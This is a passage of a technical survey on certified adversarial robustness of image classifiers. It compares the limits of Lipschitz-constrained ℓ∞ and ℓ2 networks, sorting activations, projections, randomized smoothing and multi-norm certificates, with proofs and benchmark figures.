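The row limit of 1 has a more serious consequence than shrinking typical differences. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied networks, here called ordinary ℓ∞ networks, that alternate weighted sums under this limit with 1-Lipschitz activation functions applied to each value separately. The test inputs are Boolean, meaning every value is 0 or 1.

Any two different Boolean inputs are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞, so a nearest-example network can fit any Boolean dataset with a certified radius of 1/2. Ordinary ℓ∞ networks do far worse on symmetric Boolean functions, such as OR, AND, majority and parity, whose value depends only on how many inputs are 1. For every symmetric function that isn't constant, there is a dataset on which these networks can certify a radius of at most 1/(2d), the same limit as before.

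For OR, the earlier task of detecting any white pixel, the dataset needs only d + 1 inputs. The all-zero input has label 0, and the d inputs with a single 1 have label 1. Moving from the all-zero input to the one with a 1 in position i changes the output of a first-layer neuron with weights w by at most |wᵢ|. Over all d positions, these changes add up to at most |w₁| + … + |w_d|, which is at most 1.

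A second-layer neuron takes a weighted sum of these outputs under the same limit, so its changes also add up to at most 1. The activation functions cannot enlarge any change, and the same argument applies to every later layer. The changes in each of the two class scores therefore add up to at most 1 across the d comparisons, so in at least one comparison the two scores together change by no more than 2/d. If the network classifies both inputs in that comparison correctly, their margins add up to at most 2/d. At least one of the margins is then at most 1/d, so the certified radius for that input is at most 1/(2d).

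For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the limit is about 0.0006. For some symmetric functions, such as majority, the dataset that gives this exact limit is exponentially large. But a dataset of at most d + 1 inputs is always enough to keep the radius at or below 1/d.

The limit is less strict when a class difference involves many pixels at once. Suppose a network must detect a white 4×4 square in one of 49 non-overlapping positions in a 28×28 image. The total change of 1 then only has to cover 49 comparisons, and the limit rises to 1/98, or about 0.01.

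### Is the network fragile, or only its certificate?

The theorem limits the radius that the margin certifies. Two networks with the same certificate can still differ enormously in their actual robustness.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues showed that averaging the inputs reaches the limit. In the white-pixel task, a classifier based on the mean is as fragile as its certificate indicates, because its true and certified radii are both 1/(2d).

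Another network for the same task uses the absolute value as its activation function. From two inputs x and y, it computes |x + y|/2 and |x − y|/2 and averages them. The result is

max(|x|, |y|) / 2,

and all the weights respect the limit. If d is a power of two, the network can combine the results in pairs until one number is left, which is the largest |xᵢ| divided by d. It answers 1 if this number exceeds 1/(2d). The certified radius is again 1/(2d), but now the prediction changes only if the largest value crosses 1/2. The true radius is therefore 1/2. With 4,096 inputs, the certificate is 4,096 times too small.

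Weighted sums and simple activation functions can therefore produce a robust OR classifier, but layer-by-layer norm limits cannot show that it is robust. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues expect that their theorem would not apply to networks with a more careful Lipschitz bound, though certification would be slower.

### Sorting as the missing operation

The OR argument also limits which functions an ordinary ℓ∞ network can approximate. The maximum of the d inputs is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. It equals 0 on the all-zero input and 1 on every input with a single 1, so it changes by 1 in every comparison. In at least one of them, the network's output changes by 1/d or less. On one of those two inputs, its error is therefore at least

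1/2 − 1/(2d).

Always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2 when the inputs lie between 0 and 1, so in high dimension a network of any size barely improves on a constant. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved the same for every order statistic (the k-th largest input, for any k). Around one of the bad inputs there is always a whole cube where the error is at least 0.05, and this cube extends at least 0.05 in each direction from its centre.

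Under ℓ∞, the limitation comes from the weighted sums, not from the activation function, which Anil and colleagues had identified as the cause. They proved that if an ℓ2-constrained network with a monotonic activation such as ReLU has slope 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear, so it cannot represent even |x|. Their result suggests using a non-monotonic activation, such as the absolute value. But the ℓ∞ theorem covers every 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each value separately, including the absolute value, and it forces an error of at least 1/4 even with two inputs.

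An ℓ∞-distance neuron avoids the limit because it doesn't take a weighted sum. If every stored value is −1 and the added constant is −1, then for inputs between 0 and 1 the neuron returns

‖x − w‖∞ − 1 = max(xᵢ + 1) − 1 = max xᵢ.

It changes by the full 1 in each of the d comparisons, a total of d.

Other stored values give more general logic gates. A stored 2 makes the neuron respond when that input is 0, and a stored 1/2 removes that input's effect. A single neuron can therefore compute the OR of any selection of inputs, negated or not. An AND is a negated OR of negated inputs, and every Boolean function is an OR of ANDs, so two layers can represent any Boolean function exactly. Two layers can also represent any order statistic on a bounded set of inputs. The number of neurons may grow exponentially with d for functions such as the median, but adding more layers keeps it manageable.

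### How deep a MaxMin network has to be

Anil and colleagues introduced GroupSort, an activation that sorts values within groups. It also avoids the limit if each group is at least as large as the input. Sorting large groups is slow and makes training harder, so in practice researchers use groups of two, a version called MaxMin.

MaxMin networks can approximate an order statistic only if they are deep enough. Each MaxMin output can follow either member of a pair, so the total change over the d comparisons can at most double at each activation. A network with M layers has M − 1 activations, so its total is at most 2^(M−1). Approximating an order statistic therefore takes more than ⌈log₂ d⌉ layers, which means at least 11 for MNIST and at least 13 for CIFAR-10. A depth proportional to log₂ d is also sufficient, because known sorting circuits of that depth use only pairwise comparisons.

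Representing every Boolean function takes far more depth. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues showed that if a MaxMin network computes a Boolean function, one can reduce its weights to single entries of 1 or −1 without changing its structure. This turns the network into a circuit of two-input AND and OR gates with some negations. A circuit with M layers and one output has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates, but Claude Shannon showed that most functions of d variables need on the order of 2^d/d gates. The depth must therefore grow in proportion to d. An image classifier doesn't need to represent every Boolean function, so the logarithmic limit is more relevant in practice.

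### The MNIST comparison

MaxMin networks under the ℓ∞ constraint perform badly on MNIST, as the table shows. The figures are percentages of test images. The table includes the best ReLU network that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared, which was certified with interval arithmetic. All four methods classify between 97% and 99% of the unperturbed digits correctly.

| Network | Withstands attack, 0.1 | Certified, 0.1 | Withstands attack, 0.3 | Certified, 0.3 |
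|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 84.0 | 79.0 | 34.0 | 2.0 |
| ℓ∞-distance net (2021) | 97.85 | 97.73 | 94.62 | 92.64 |
| SortNet | 98.21 | 98.14 | 94.64 | 93.40 |
| ReLU network, interval arithmetic | – | 97.95 | – | 93.10 |

The collapse at 0.3 only loosely matches the theory of Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, who take it as confirmation because earlier work had used MaxMin networks of at most four layers. On the OR dataset with 784 inputs, the doubling argument limits a four-layer MaxMin network to a certified radius of about 0.005. The actual four-layer network certified 79% of digits at 0.1, twenty times that radius. Digits differ in many pixels, so they are much easier to tell apart than the inputs in the OR dataset.

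Optimisation and network size are other possible causes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues suspected that optimisation was the main problem, because training has to keep projecting the weights back onto the constraint. Their ℓ∞-distance net also used about 28 times as many basic operations per image as the MaxMin network. No experiment has separated the effects of depth, size and optimisation. The MaxMin figures at 0.3 are also approximate, because Zhang, Cai and colleagues took them from graphs.

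Part of the collapse is real fragility. At 0.3, the MaxMin network classified 97% of unperturbed images correctly but only 34% under attack, so attacks succeeded on about 65% of the images it had classified correctly. The further drop to 2% certified accuracy may come from a loose bound. The ReLU network alternates weighted sums with a simple activation, like the networks in the theorem, yet its certified accuracy at 0.3 is within half a percentage point of SortNet's. Its certificate is computed separately for each image and doesn't rely on a limit of 1 for every row.

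### What changes between ℓ2 and larger p

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that their results do not apply to ℓ2. They describe a "phase transition" in what ordinary networks can express as p increases from 2 to a large number, but leave open how it happens at the values in between.

The absolute-value network shows where the difference comes from. Under ℓ2, the first step can be a rotation by 45 degrees, which turns (x, y) into ((x + y)/√2, (x − y)/√2). Taking absolute values and rotating back gives max(|x|, |y|) exactly, with no division by 2. Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin and the absolute value are equally expressive under ℓ2, essentially for this reason. Under ℓ∞, each row of the rotation has an ℓ1 norm of √2. The network uses the rotation twice, so it has to divide by √2 twice, which halves the signal in every round.

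For p between 2 and infinity, the same calculation gives a loss of 2^(1−2/p) per round. Combining d inputs takes log₂ d rounds, so the total loss is

d^(1−2/p).

| p | Loss with 4,096 inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 8 | 512 |
| ∞ | 4,096 |

No ordinary network can do better at either end of the table, but a cleverer construction might do better in between. If the formula is a fair guide, the loss grows smoothly with p for images of a fixed size, but for every p above 2 it also grows without limit as d increases, so p = 2 is still a threshold. Randomized smoothing also has a threshold at p = 2, above which its largest useful radius shrinks roughly as d^(1/p − 1/2). Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ask why two such different methods depend on p so similarly.

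On the OR dataset, replacing the ℓ2 constraint with an ℓ∞ constraint gives an even weaker ℓ∞ certificate than converting the ℓ2 certificate. An ℓ2 network of rotations and absolute values can compute the maximum exactly and certify an ℓ2 radius of 1/2, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1/128 with 4,096 inputs. An ordinary network built for ℓ∞ can certify a radius of at most 1/8,192.

### What ℓ2 networks can express

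The ℓ2 constraint has its own weakness, which appears in attempts to prove that ℓ2 networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. A standard proof combines networks that compute f and g into one that computes max(f, g). The combined network runs both on the same input, so their first weight matrices must be stacked. Stacking never raises the norm under ℓ∞, but under ℓ2, stacking two matrices whose largest singular values are 1 can produce a matrix whose largest singular value is √2.

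For this reason, Anil and colleagues could prove universality for MaxMin networks only when the later layers have ℓ∞ limits, although a mixed-norm first layer lets the input be measured in ℓ2. They left open whether networks with ℓ2 limits throughout are universal, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues still listed the question as open in 2022.

Experiments give some reason for optimism. Anil and colleagues found no 1-Lipschitz function that their ℓ2-constrained sorting networks failed to approximate. In one test, they trained networks to estimate a distance between two probability distributions whose true value was 1. Reaching that value required a cone-shaped function with slope 1 everywhere. With 512 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks reached 0.46, MaxMin networks 0.72, and networks that sorted the whole layer 1.00. With seven layers, MaxMin reached 0.88. With 128 inputs, MaxMin reached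 0.87 with three layers and 0.95 with seven. So depth also matters under ℓ2, at least for what training can find, but MaxMin still does much better than ReLU.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved universality under ℓ2 for a different design. Their residual layer computes

x − τ · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where τ lies between 0 and 2 divided by the square of W's largest singular value. This is one step of gradient descent on a convex function, and a step of that size never moves two points further apart. With τ = 2, b = 0 and W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), the layer maps (0.2, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.2) and leaves (0.7, 0.2) alone. In other words, it sorts the pair. ReLU can do this here because the layer also passes its input through unchanged, which the networks in Anil and colleagues' theorem do not.

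The first theorem of Murari and colleagues allows unlimited width and depth and puts no explicit limit on the first weight matrix, but it considers only networks that are 1-Lipschitz overall. The reason is again that copying the input can increase its norm, and the proof needs a copy to run two networks side by side. Existing versions of the architecture give the first matrix a norm of 1, and Murari and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't cover these. They suggest leaving the matrix free and penalising steep slopes during training, but that would give up the built-in guarantee.

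The second theorem puts explicit limits on every part of the network and needs a width of only d + 3, or 3,075 for CIFAR-10. The network carries the input x and three working numbers. It computes one linear function of x at a time and uses the working numbers to keep a running minimum and a running maximum. This is enough because every piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear ones. Keeping x while also storing a function of it is a form of copying, so individual steps may stretch ℓ2 distances. Murari and colleagues therefore measure a change in the hidden values as the largest of four changes, one for each working number and one for the Euclidean length of the change in x. Under this measure, as under ℓ∞, copying doesn't increase distances, and the whole network is still 1-Lipschitz with respect to ℓ2 changes in the input.

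Zhang, Cai and colleagues' universality theorem for ℓ∞-distance nets requires a width of only d + 2. Both this theorem and the ℓ2 one allow unlimited depth, so neither shows how well a network of practical size will perform. The ℓ2 theorem also covers only a single output, which is enough for two classes. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues show that their networks can still approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but those networks need not be 1-Lipschitz, and without that property their margins don't certify robustness.

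## Can an added layer, a projection or noise avoid the loss?

Rebuilding every layer for a second norm is difficult, so some methods change only what happens before the network. They add a first layer that converts between norms, discard part of the image, or add random noise. Another method measures the gradient at each image without changing the network or its input.

### A first layer that changes the norm

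The universality proof of Anil and colleagues uses one norm for the first layer's input and another for its output. For an ℓ2 threat model, each row of the first matrix has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1. Every later matrix follows the ℓ∞ rule, which limits each row's ℓ1 norm to 1, and MaxMin is applied between the layers.

This gives a valid ℓ2 certificate. If the input changes by δ, a first-layer neuron with weights w changes by |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂. No later layer can increase the largest change, so every score moves by at most ‖δ‖₂, and a margin of m certifies an ℓ2 radius of m/2. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau, 2021) proves that all networks of this kind are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2.

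The mixed design gives a stronger signal than a purely ℓ∞ design. It allows a row whose entries all equal 1/√d, whereas an ℓ∞ design would have to divide that row by √d. On CIFAR-10, brightening all 3,072 values by ε moves this neuron by 55ε in the mixed design and by only ε in the ℓ∞ design. But the same row lets an ℓ∞ attacker move the neuron by 55ε, so the mixed network's guaranteed ℓ∞ radius may be as small as m/(2√d). The layer therefore replaces the ℓ∞ guarantee with an ℓ2 guarantee.

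### The cost in width

The later layers can distinguish two inputs only by the difference between their first-layer outputs, measured in ℓ∞. For a first layer with weight matrix W, let c be the largest constant such that ‖Wδ‖∞ ≥ c · ‖δ‖₂ for every perturbation δ. If W is square and orthogonal, c is only 1/√d, because some perturbation makes the same angle with every row of W and so changes all d outputs by the same amount.

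Adding rows raises c very slowly. For a row of length 1, the unit vectors δ with |w·δ| ≥ c form two opposite caps on the sphere. A standard bound limits their share of the surface to 2e^(−dc²/2). With n rows, the caps must cover the whole sphere, so

n ≥ ½ · e^(dc²/2).

For c = 1/2 on CIFAR-10, this is more than 10^166 neurons. Zhang, Cai and colleagues' hidden layers are 5,120 neurons wide, and at that width c can be at most 0.078.

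This limits what the network can compute. For example, the function ‖x‖₂ on the unit ball is 0 at the centre and 1 on the surface. In the direction that the first layer shrinks most, the network's output changes by at most c between the centre and the surface, so its error at one of those two points is at least (1 − c)/2. With 5,120 first-layer neurons, that error is at least 0.46, while always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 0.5. Anil and colleagues' theorem still holds because it allows unlimited width.

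Tanielian and colleagues show that a network of order (2√d/e)^(d²) neurons is enough to approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 on the d-dimensional unit cube to within an error e. For CIFAR-10 and an error of 0.1, this upper bound has about 29 million digits. Far fewer neurons are enough for simple functions. If the function is made of q linear pieces, each on a convex region, 3q² + q − 1 neurons suffice whatever the dimension, which is 30,099 neurons for 100 pieces. Han, Ji and Xv (2026), in *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods*, rely on constrained GroupSort networks to solve differential equations and state that the required sizes depend on the dimension.

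An image classifier only has to preserve the differences that separate the classes. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart in ℓ2 and the first layer shrinks their difference to cD, their certified radii add up to at most cD. The exponential width is necessary only for a layer that has to work for every 1-Lipschitz function. Training can align the layer's rows with the differences between classes, so that width may be unnecessary for real images.

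### Why no change of coordinates helps

An idea that needs less computation is to replace the pixel values with d other linear combinations of them, chosen so that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ lengths agree better. Suppose an invertible matrix T does this and satisfies ‖Tδ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ for every perturbation δ. Then for some nonzero δ, ‖Tδ‖∞ must be smaller than ‖δ‖₂ by a factor of at least √d.

For the proof, let S be the inverse of T, and let s be a list of d independent random signs, each 1 or −1. The average of ‖Ss‖₂² over all sign patterns is the sum of the squares of S's entries, because the products of different signs average to zero. Call the square root of this sum ‖S‖F. At least one sign pattern must reach or exceed the average, so it satisfies ‖Ss‖₂ ≥ ‖S‖F.

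Each row of T has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1, so ‖T‖F ≤ √d. The product TS is the identity matrix, whose diagonal adds up to d, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

d ≤ ‖T‖F · ‖S‖F ≤ √d · ‖S‖F.

So ‖S‖F is at least √d. The perturbation δ = Ss therefore has ℓ2 norm at least √d, while Tδ = s has ℓ∞ norm 1.

The smallest ratio that any invertible linear map can achieve between two norms is called their Banach–Mazur distance. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ it is √d, which the identity matrix already achieves by leaving the pixels as they are. Rotating the colour space, taking a Fourier transform or rescaling pixels therefore cannot lower the ratio.

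Extra outputs can help when the layer goes from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, although exponentially many are needed, as shown above. They do not help in the other direction, where the layer is placed before an ℓ2-Lipschitz network to give it an ℓ∞ guarantee. Suppose a linear layer S, with any number of outputs, satisfies ‖Sδ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖∞ for every δ. The averaging argument then shows that the squares of S's entries add up to at most 1. At least one of its d columns therefore has length at most 1/√d, so the layer shrinks a change to that one input value by a factor of √d or more. A nonlinear layer has the same problem, because wherever it has a derivative, the derivative is a matrix with the same property.

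### Projecting the image onto a subspace

A layer that discards some differences entirely can do better. An orthogonal projection onto a k-dimensional subspace keeps the part of the image that lies in the subspace and removes the rest. If Π is its matrix and the network classifies Πx, a perturbation δ affects the prediction only through Πδ. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r then converts to an ℓ∞ certificate of radius r/κ, where

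κ = the largest ‖Πδ‖₂ over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 1.

This is the ∞→2 operator norm of Π. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) proposes κ as the measure of how robust a subspace is. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses κ to convert certificates.

Random signs also show that κ is at least √k, where k is the rank of the orthogonal projection Π. The average of ‖Πs‖₂² over random sign vectors s is the sum of the squares of Π's entries, which equals k, so ‖Πs‖₂ is at least √k for some s. Orthogonal projections never increase Euclidean length, so κ is at most ‖s‖₂ = √d.

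A low rank does not guarantee a low κ. Keeping k pixels and discarding the others gives κ = √k, but projecting onto the single direction in which all pixels brighten together has rank 1 and gives κ = √d. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves the image by ε√d along that direction. In general, κ is the largest ℓ1 norm of any unit vector in the subspace. The network's gradient always lies in the subspace, so κ limits its ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, just as √d does for an unrestricted gradient.

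Any subspace of ordinary pixel values that keeps overall brightness contains the uniform direction and so has κ = √d. Shrinking an image to a lower resolution projects it onto such a subspace, so it gains nothing by this measure. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues instead apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites each colour channel as a sum of wave patterns. Uniform brightness then becomes a single coefficient, and most of an image's content lies in a few hundred coefficients.

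### Computing κ

Computing κ exactly is NP-hard. A search for a damaging δ gives only a lower bound, and a certificate needs an upper one. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues start from the fact that κ² is the largest value of xᵀΠx when no entry of x exceeds 1 in size. Give each coordinate a positive weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to d, and let A be the diagonal matrix of these weights. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of A^(−1/2) Π A^(−1/2), then

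xᵀΠx ≤ λ · Σαᵢxᵢ² ≤ λd,

so κ is at most √(λd). Equal weights give λ = 1 and the trivial bound √d. At each step, the algorithm finds the eigenvector that belongs to λ, rescales it into a candidate x, and raises the weights of the coordinates where that x exceeds the limit of 1. Every set of weights gives a valid bound, so the algorithm can stop at any time and keep the best one. The limit of this process overstates κ² by a factor of at most π/2, and so κ by at most 25%.

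Awasthi, Jain and colleagues choose the subspace by combining ordinary principal component analysis, which finds the directions that capture most of the variation, with a version that favours sparse directions. The table compares the resulting κ with its limits on CIFAR-10.

| Subspace, DCT coefficients | Rank k | √k | κ | √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour channel, Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues | 200 | 14.1 | 19–21 | 32 |
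| One colour channel, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues | 200 | 14.1 | at most 17.5 | 32 |
| All three channels, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues | 600 | 24.5 | at most 30.2 | 55.4 |

With the projection, an ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 converts to an ℓ∞ certificate of 1.19/255, which is 1.8 times the 0.65/255 obtained without it. A better subspace of the same rank could not raise this gain much, because the conversion divides by 30.2 and that divisor cannot fall below 24.5 at this rank. A tenfold gain would require a rank of 30 or less, which would discard much more of the image.

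Awasthi, Jain and colleagues combined the projection with randomized smoothing. The projection also improved the ℓ2 certificate. Noise confined to 600 of 3,072 dimensions has a smaller total length, so they could make it stronger in each direction with less loss of accuracy. One of their networks certified at least 35% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1 and classified about 65% of clean images correctly. The earlier method classified only about 50% of clean images correctly at the same certified level. Together with the smaller conversion factor, this improvement gave clearly higher ℓ∞ certified accuracy over a range of radii. An ℓ2-Lipschitz network could use the same conversion, because a projection is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2.

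These ℓ∞ certificates limit the change to each DCT coefficient, not each pixel. Brightening every pixel of a channel by ε changes one coefficient by 32ε, so a DCT radius of ρ covers a uniform pixel change of at most ρ/32. Converting an ℓ2 radius r to a DCT radius of r/30.2 and then back to pixels guarantees a pixel radius of only r/967, far smaller than the r/55.4 available directly. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues argue that the DCT threat model is useful in its own right. They changed a few random coefficients of CIFAR-10 images by large amounts while keeping the pixel changes below 0.09, and the alterations were plainly visible. This supports limiting large changes to single coefficients, but such a limit does not protect against an attacker who works within a pixel limit.

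### Measuring the gradient at the image

An ℓ2-Lipschitz network's converted certificate assumes the steepest gradient that the design allows, spread as evenly as possible. A certificate can instead use the actual ℓ1 norm of the gradient at the image and pay the dimension factor only on the error of the linear approximation. By the bound from Entesari and Fazlyab described earlier, a margin m certifies an ℓ∞ radius of ε if

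m > ε‖g‖₁ + ½ · K · d · ε²,

where K again limits how fast g, the gradient of the gap between the two leading scores, can change.

Whether this method requires a smaller margin than plain conversion depends on the radius. Suppose K is 1 and the gradient g has the largest ℓ2 norm the design allows, but is spread across the inputs only as evenly as Gaussian noise, so that ‖g‖₁ is 80% of √(2d). On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 then requires a margin of 0.59, slightly less than the 0.61 required by conversion. A radius of 8/255 requires 3.48, compared with 2.46 for conversion, because the method's error term grows with the square of ε√d. This is the ℓ2 length of the longest perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball, and it reaches 1.74 at 8/255. The method helps most where the gradient is much smaller than the global bound.

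Entesari and Fazlyab reduce the error term by also using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes near the image. The gap can then fall by at most

ε‖g‖₁ + ½ · λ · d · ε² + (H/6) · (ε√d)³.

Here λ is the strongest curvature at the image in a direction that lowers the gap (or zero if there is none), and H limits how fast the curvature changes. The bound using λ and H improves on the first bound when ε√d is at most 3(K − λ)/H, so the range of useful radii shrinks as images get larger. All the quantities are valid upper bounds, so the verifier can compute both versions and the plain Lipschitz bound, then keep the best.

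When the result is still too loose, their program splits the input region into smaller boxes and bounds each separately. They tested it on a network that steers a simulated quadrotor from six input values. At a coarse tolerance, using the Hessian cut the number of boxes from about 908,000 to 120,000 and the running time from 320 to 109 seconds. At a tolerance ten times finer, it cut the number of boxes from 1.6 million to 435,000 but the running time by only 4%, because each box took longer to process.

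The experiment provides little evidence about images because it has six inputs, so √d is only 2.4. Halving every side of the input box gives 64 pieces in six dimensions but 2^3072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so an image classifier would have to rely on the unsplit bound.

### Adding noise to the input

Randomized smoothing can take its majority vote with any underlying network, called the base classifier, so it might seem free of the limits that come from layer design. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely classes under the noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the certified ℓ2 radius is

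(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. With probabilities of 99% and 1%, the radius is 2.33σ. It does not depend on d, but converting it to ℓ∞ divides it by √d.

Noise of another shape might avoid this division, and three groups showed in 2020 that it cannot. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, symmetric, and has standard deviation σ. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the input values and compares the sum with a threshold. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the sum by εd. Once ε is a few times σ/√d, the attacker's shift exceeds the noise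 and the prediction changes. The exact bound on the certified ℓ∞ radius is

σ/(2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

At probabilities of 99% and 1%, this equals 7.07σ/√d, so noise of this kind can improve on the Gaussian certificate by at most a factor of about three.

Matching the noise to the ℓ∞ ball, which is a cube, makes the certificate worse. Kumar and colleagues show that if the noise is uniform on a cube of half-width b in d dimensions, the certified ℓ∞ radius is below 2b/d. With b = 1, that bound is 0.17/255 on CIFAR-10. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) found that cubes are the right shape for ℓ1, where uniform noise raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 14% to 25% at a radius of 4. For ℓ∞, the ideal shape is a complicated polytope that a sphere approximates well in high dimension, so the designer returns to Gaussian noise.

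Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independent coordinates and ask how much noise is necessary. If a guarantee is to hold for every base classifier, shifting the noise by any allowed perturbation must leave its distribution almost unchanged. Otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift. They prove that for an ℓ∞ radius ε and a gap Δ between the two class probabilities, the average variance per pixel must be at least

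ε² · d · (1 − Δ) / (800 · Δ²).

For a radius of 8/255 and a gap of 0.5, this requires a standard deviation of at least 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on 224×224 images, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 minimum is small, and far below the 2.6 that Gaussian noise would need to give the same guarantee. But both requirements grow with d at the same rate, and Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do.

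Yang and colleagues prove the most general limit, which allows the noise distribution to vary from one input to another and requires only two conditions. First, if one class is clearly more likely than the other at some input, it must remain more likely within a radius ε of that input. Second, for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier must be able to tell their noisy versions apart. For ℓp norms with p above 2, ε can then be at most of order d^(1/p − 1/2), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞.

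The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions that must keep near images near and far images distinguishable. Changing each of the d input values by 1 or −1 at random gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of exactly 1, however large d is. In the space of distributions, these d changes add up to a total of order √d on average. Any such map must therefore distort distances by a factor of about √d.

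The theorem does not specify the constant in front of 1/√d. On CIFAR-10, 1/√d itself is 4.6/255, which lies between 2/255, where converted smoothing certificates were still competitive, and 8/255, where they were not.

Under ℓ2, the limit on the radius that smoothing can certify does not shrink with the dimension d if the noise is Gaussian with a fixed σ. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a result in which the certified ℓ2 radius is at most 5/√d times a typical length of the noise. For this Gaussian noise, the typical length is σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ in any dimension. The limit falls by a factor of √d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as d grows.

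### Limits on the certificate, and an unexplained likeness

All three groups assume that the certificate uses only the class probabilities and must hold for every base classifier that produces them. A particular smoothed classifier can be much more robust than such a certificate guarantees. For example, if the base classifier only compares one input value with a threshold, the converted ℓ∞ certificate is 55 times too small on CIFAR-10, as it was for the one-pixel linear classifier.

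Knowing more about the base classifier is therefore one way around the limit. For example, the projection of Awasthi, Jain and colleagues guarantees that the classifier ignores most directions. Yang and colleagues mention a method that collects many more statistics about the classifier's noisy outputs but takes about 100 times as much computation. They also point out that they proved their theorem for two classes, and that a method using all the classes jointly might avoid the limit. The limit applies to existing methods because they compare only the top two classes.

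Ordinary ℓ∞ networks and smoothing share a threshold at p = 2, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues left open why. Part of the answer is that Gaussian smoothing turns any classifier into one with a bounded ℓ2 slope, so its ℓ∞ certificate loses a factor of √d for the same dual-norm reason as an ℓ2-Lipschitz network's. That does not explain why every other kind of noise also fails, or why networks constrained directly in ℓ∞ have trouble at the same p.

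The two limits also differ in size and cause. Smoothing loses a factor of order √d under ℓ∞, while ordinary ℓ∞ networks lose a factor of d on the Boolean datasets. For p between 2 and infinity, the loss in the absolute-value construction, d^(1−2/p), is the square of smoothing's d^(1/2−1/p), but nobody has proved that the construction is the best possible. In both proofs, the attacker gains from many small changes that add up. Sorting removes the obstacle for networks, but no choice of noise does the same for smoothing, because Yang and colleagues' theorem covers every distribution.

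## Can one classifier be certified under several norms at once?

A converted certificate is derived from one radius and a norm inequality. A verifier can instead check the same classifier separately for each norm. The threat model is then a union of balls, so the attacker may use any perturbation that lies in at least one of them, and an image is certified only if every check succeeds. Several types of classifier pass this test at useful radii, all using a separate calculation for each norm.

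### Two guarantees that give a third

Suppose a two-class classifier is affine, f(x) = w·x + b, with f(x) positive at the image. Its ℓ1 distance to the decision boundary is f(x)/‖w‖∞, and its ℓ∞ distance is f(x)/‖w‖₁. If these are at least ε1 and ε∞, then ‖w‖∞ ≤ f(x)/ε1 and ‖w‖₁ ≤ f(x)/ε∞. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest weight times the sum of all the weights, in absolute value, so

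‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖∞ · ‖w‖₁ ≤ f(x)² / (ε1 · ε∞).

The ℓ2 distance, f(x)/‖w‖₂, is therefore at least √(ε1 · ε∞), whatever the input dimension d.

Croce and Hein reach this result geometrically and give the exact radius. An affine classifier assigns each class a half-space. A half-space that contains both the ℓ1 ball and the ℓ∞ ball also contains their convex hull, which includes every point on a line segment between the two. The largest ℓ2 ball inside this hull has radius

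ε1 / √(ε1/ε∞ − α + α²),

where α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞. If the ratio is a whole number, this is exactly √(ε1 · ε∞). Otherwise it is very slightly larger. They prove a similar formula for every ℓp norm between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments use an ℓ1 radius of 2 and an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, which together give an ℓ2 radius of √(4/255), or 0.125. Converting each certificate separately with the norm inequalities gives much smaller ℓ2 radii, 0.008 from the ℓ∞ certificate and 2/√3072, or 0.036, from the ℓ1 certificate. The convex hull helps most when ε1 is √d times ε∞, where its ℓ2 radius is 3.8 times that of the plain union on MNIST and 5.3 times on CIFAR-10.

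### Why the boundary has to be flat

A classifier with a curved boundary could be safe on both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls and nowhere else. For example, a CIFAR-10 perturbation could change one value by slightly more than 2/255 and each of the other 3,071 by slightly more than 0.165/255. It would lie outside both balls, yet its ℓ2 norm would be only 0.037. A curved boundary could pass through this point without entering either ball, but a flat one could not, because the point is well inside the balls' convex hull.

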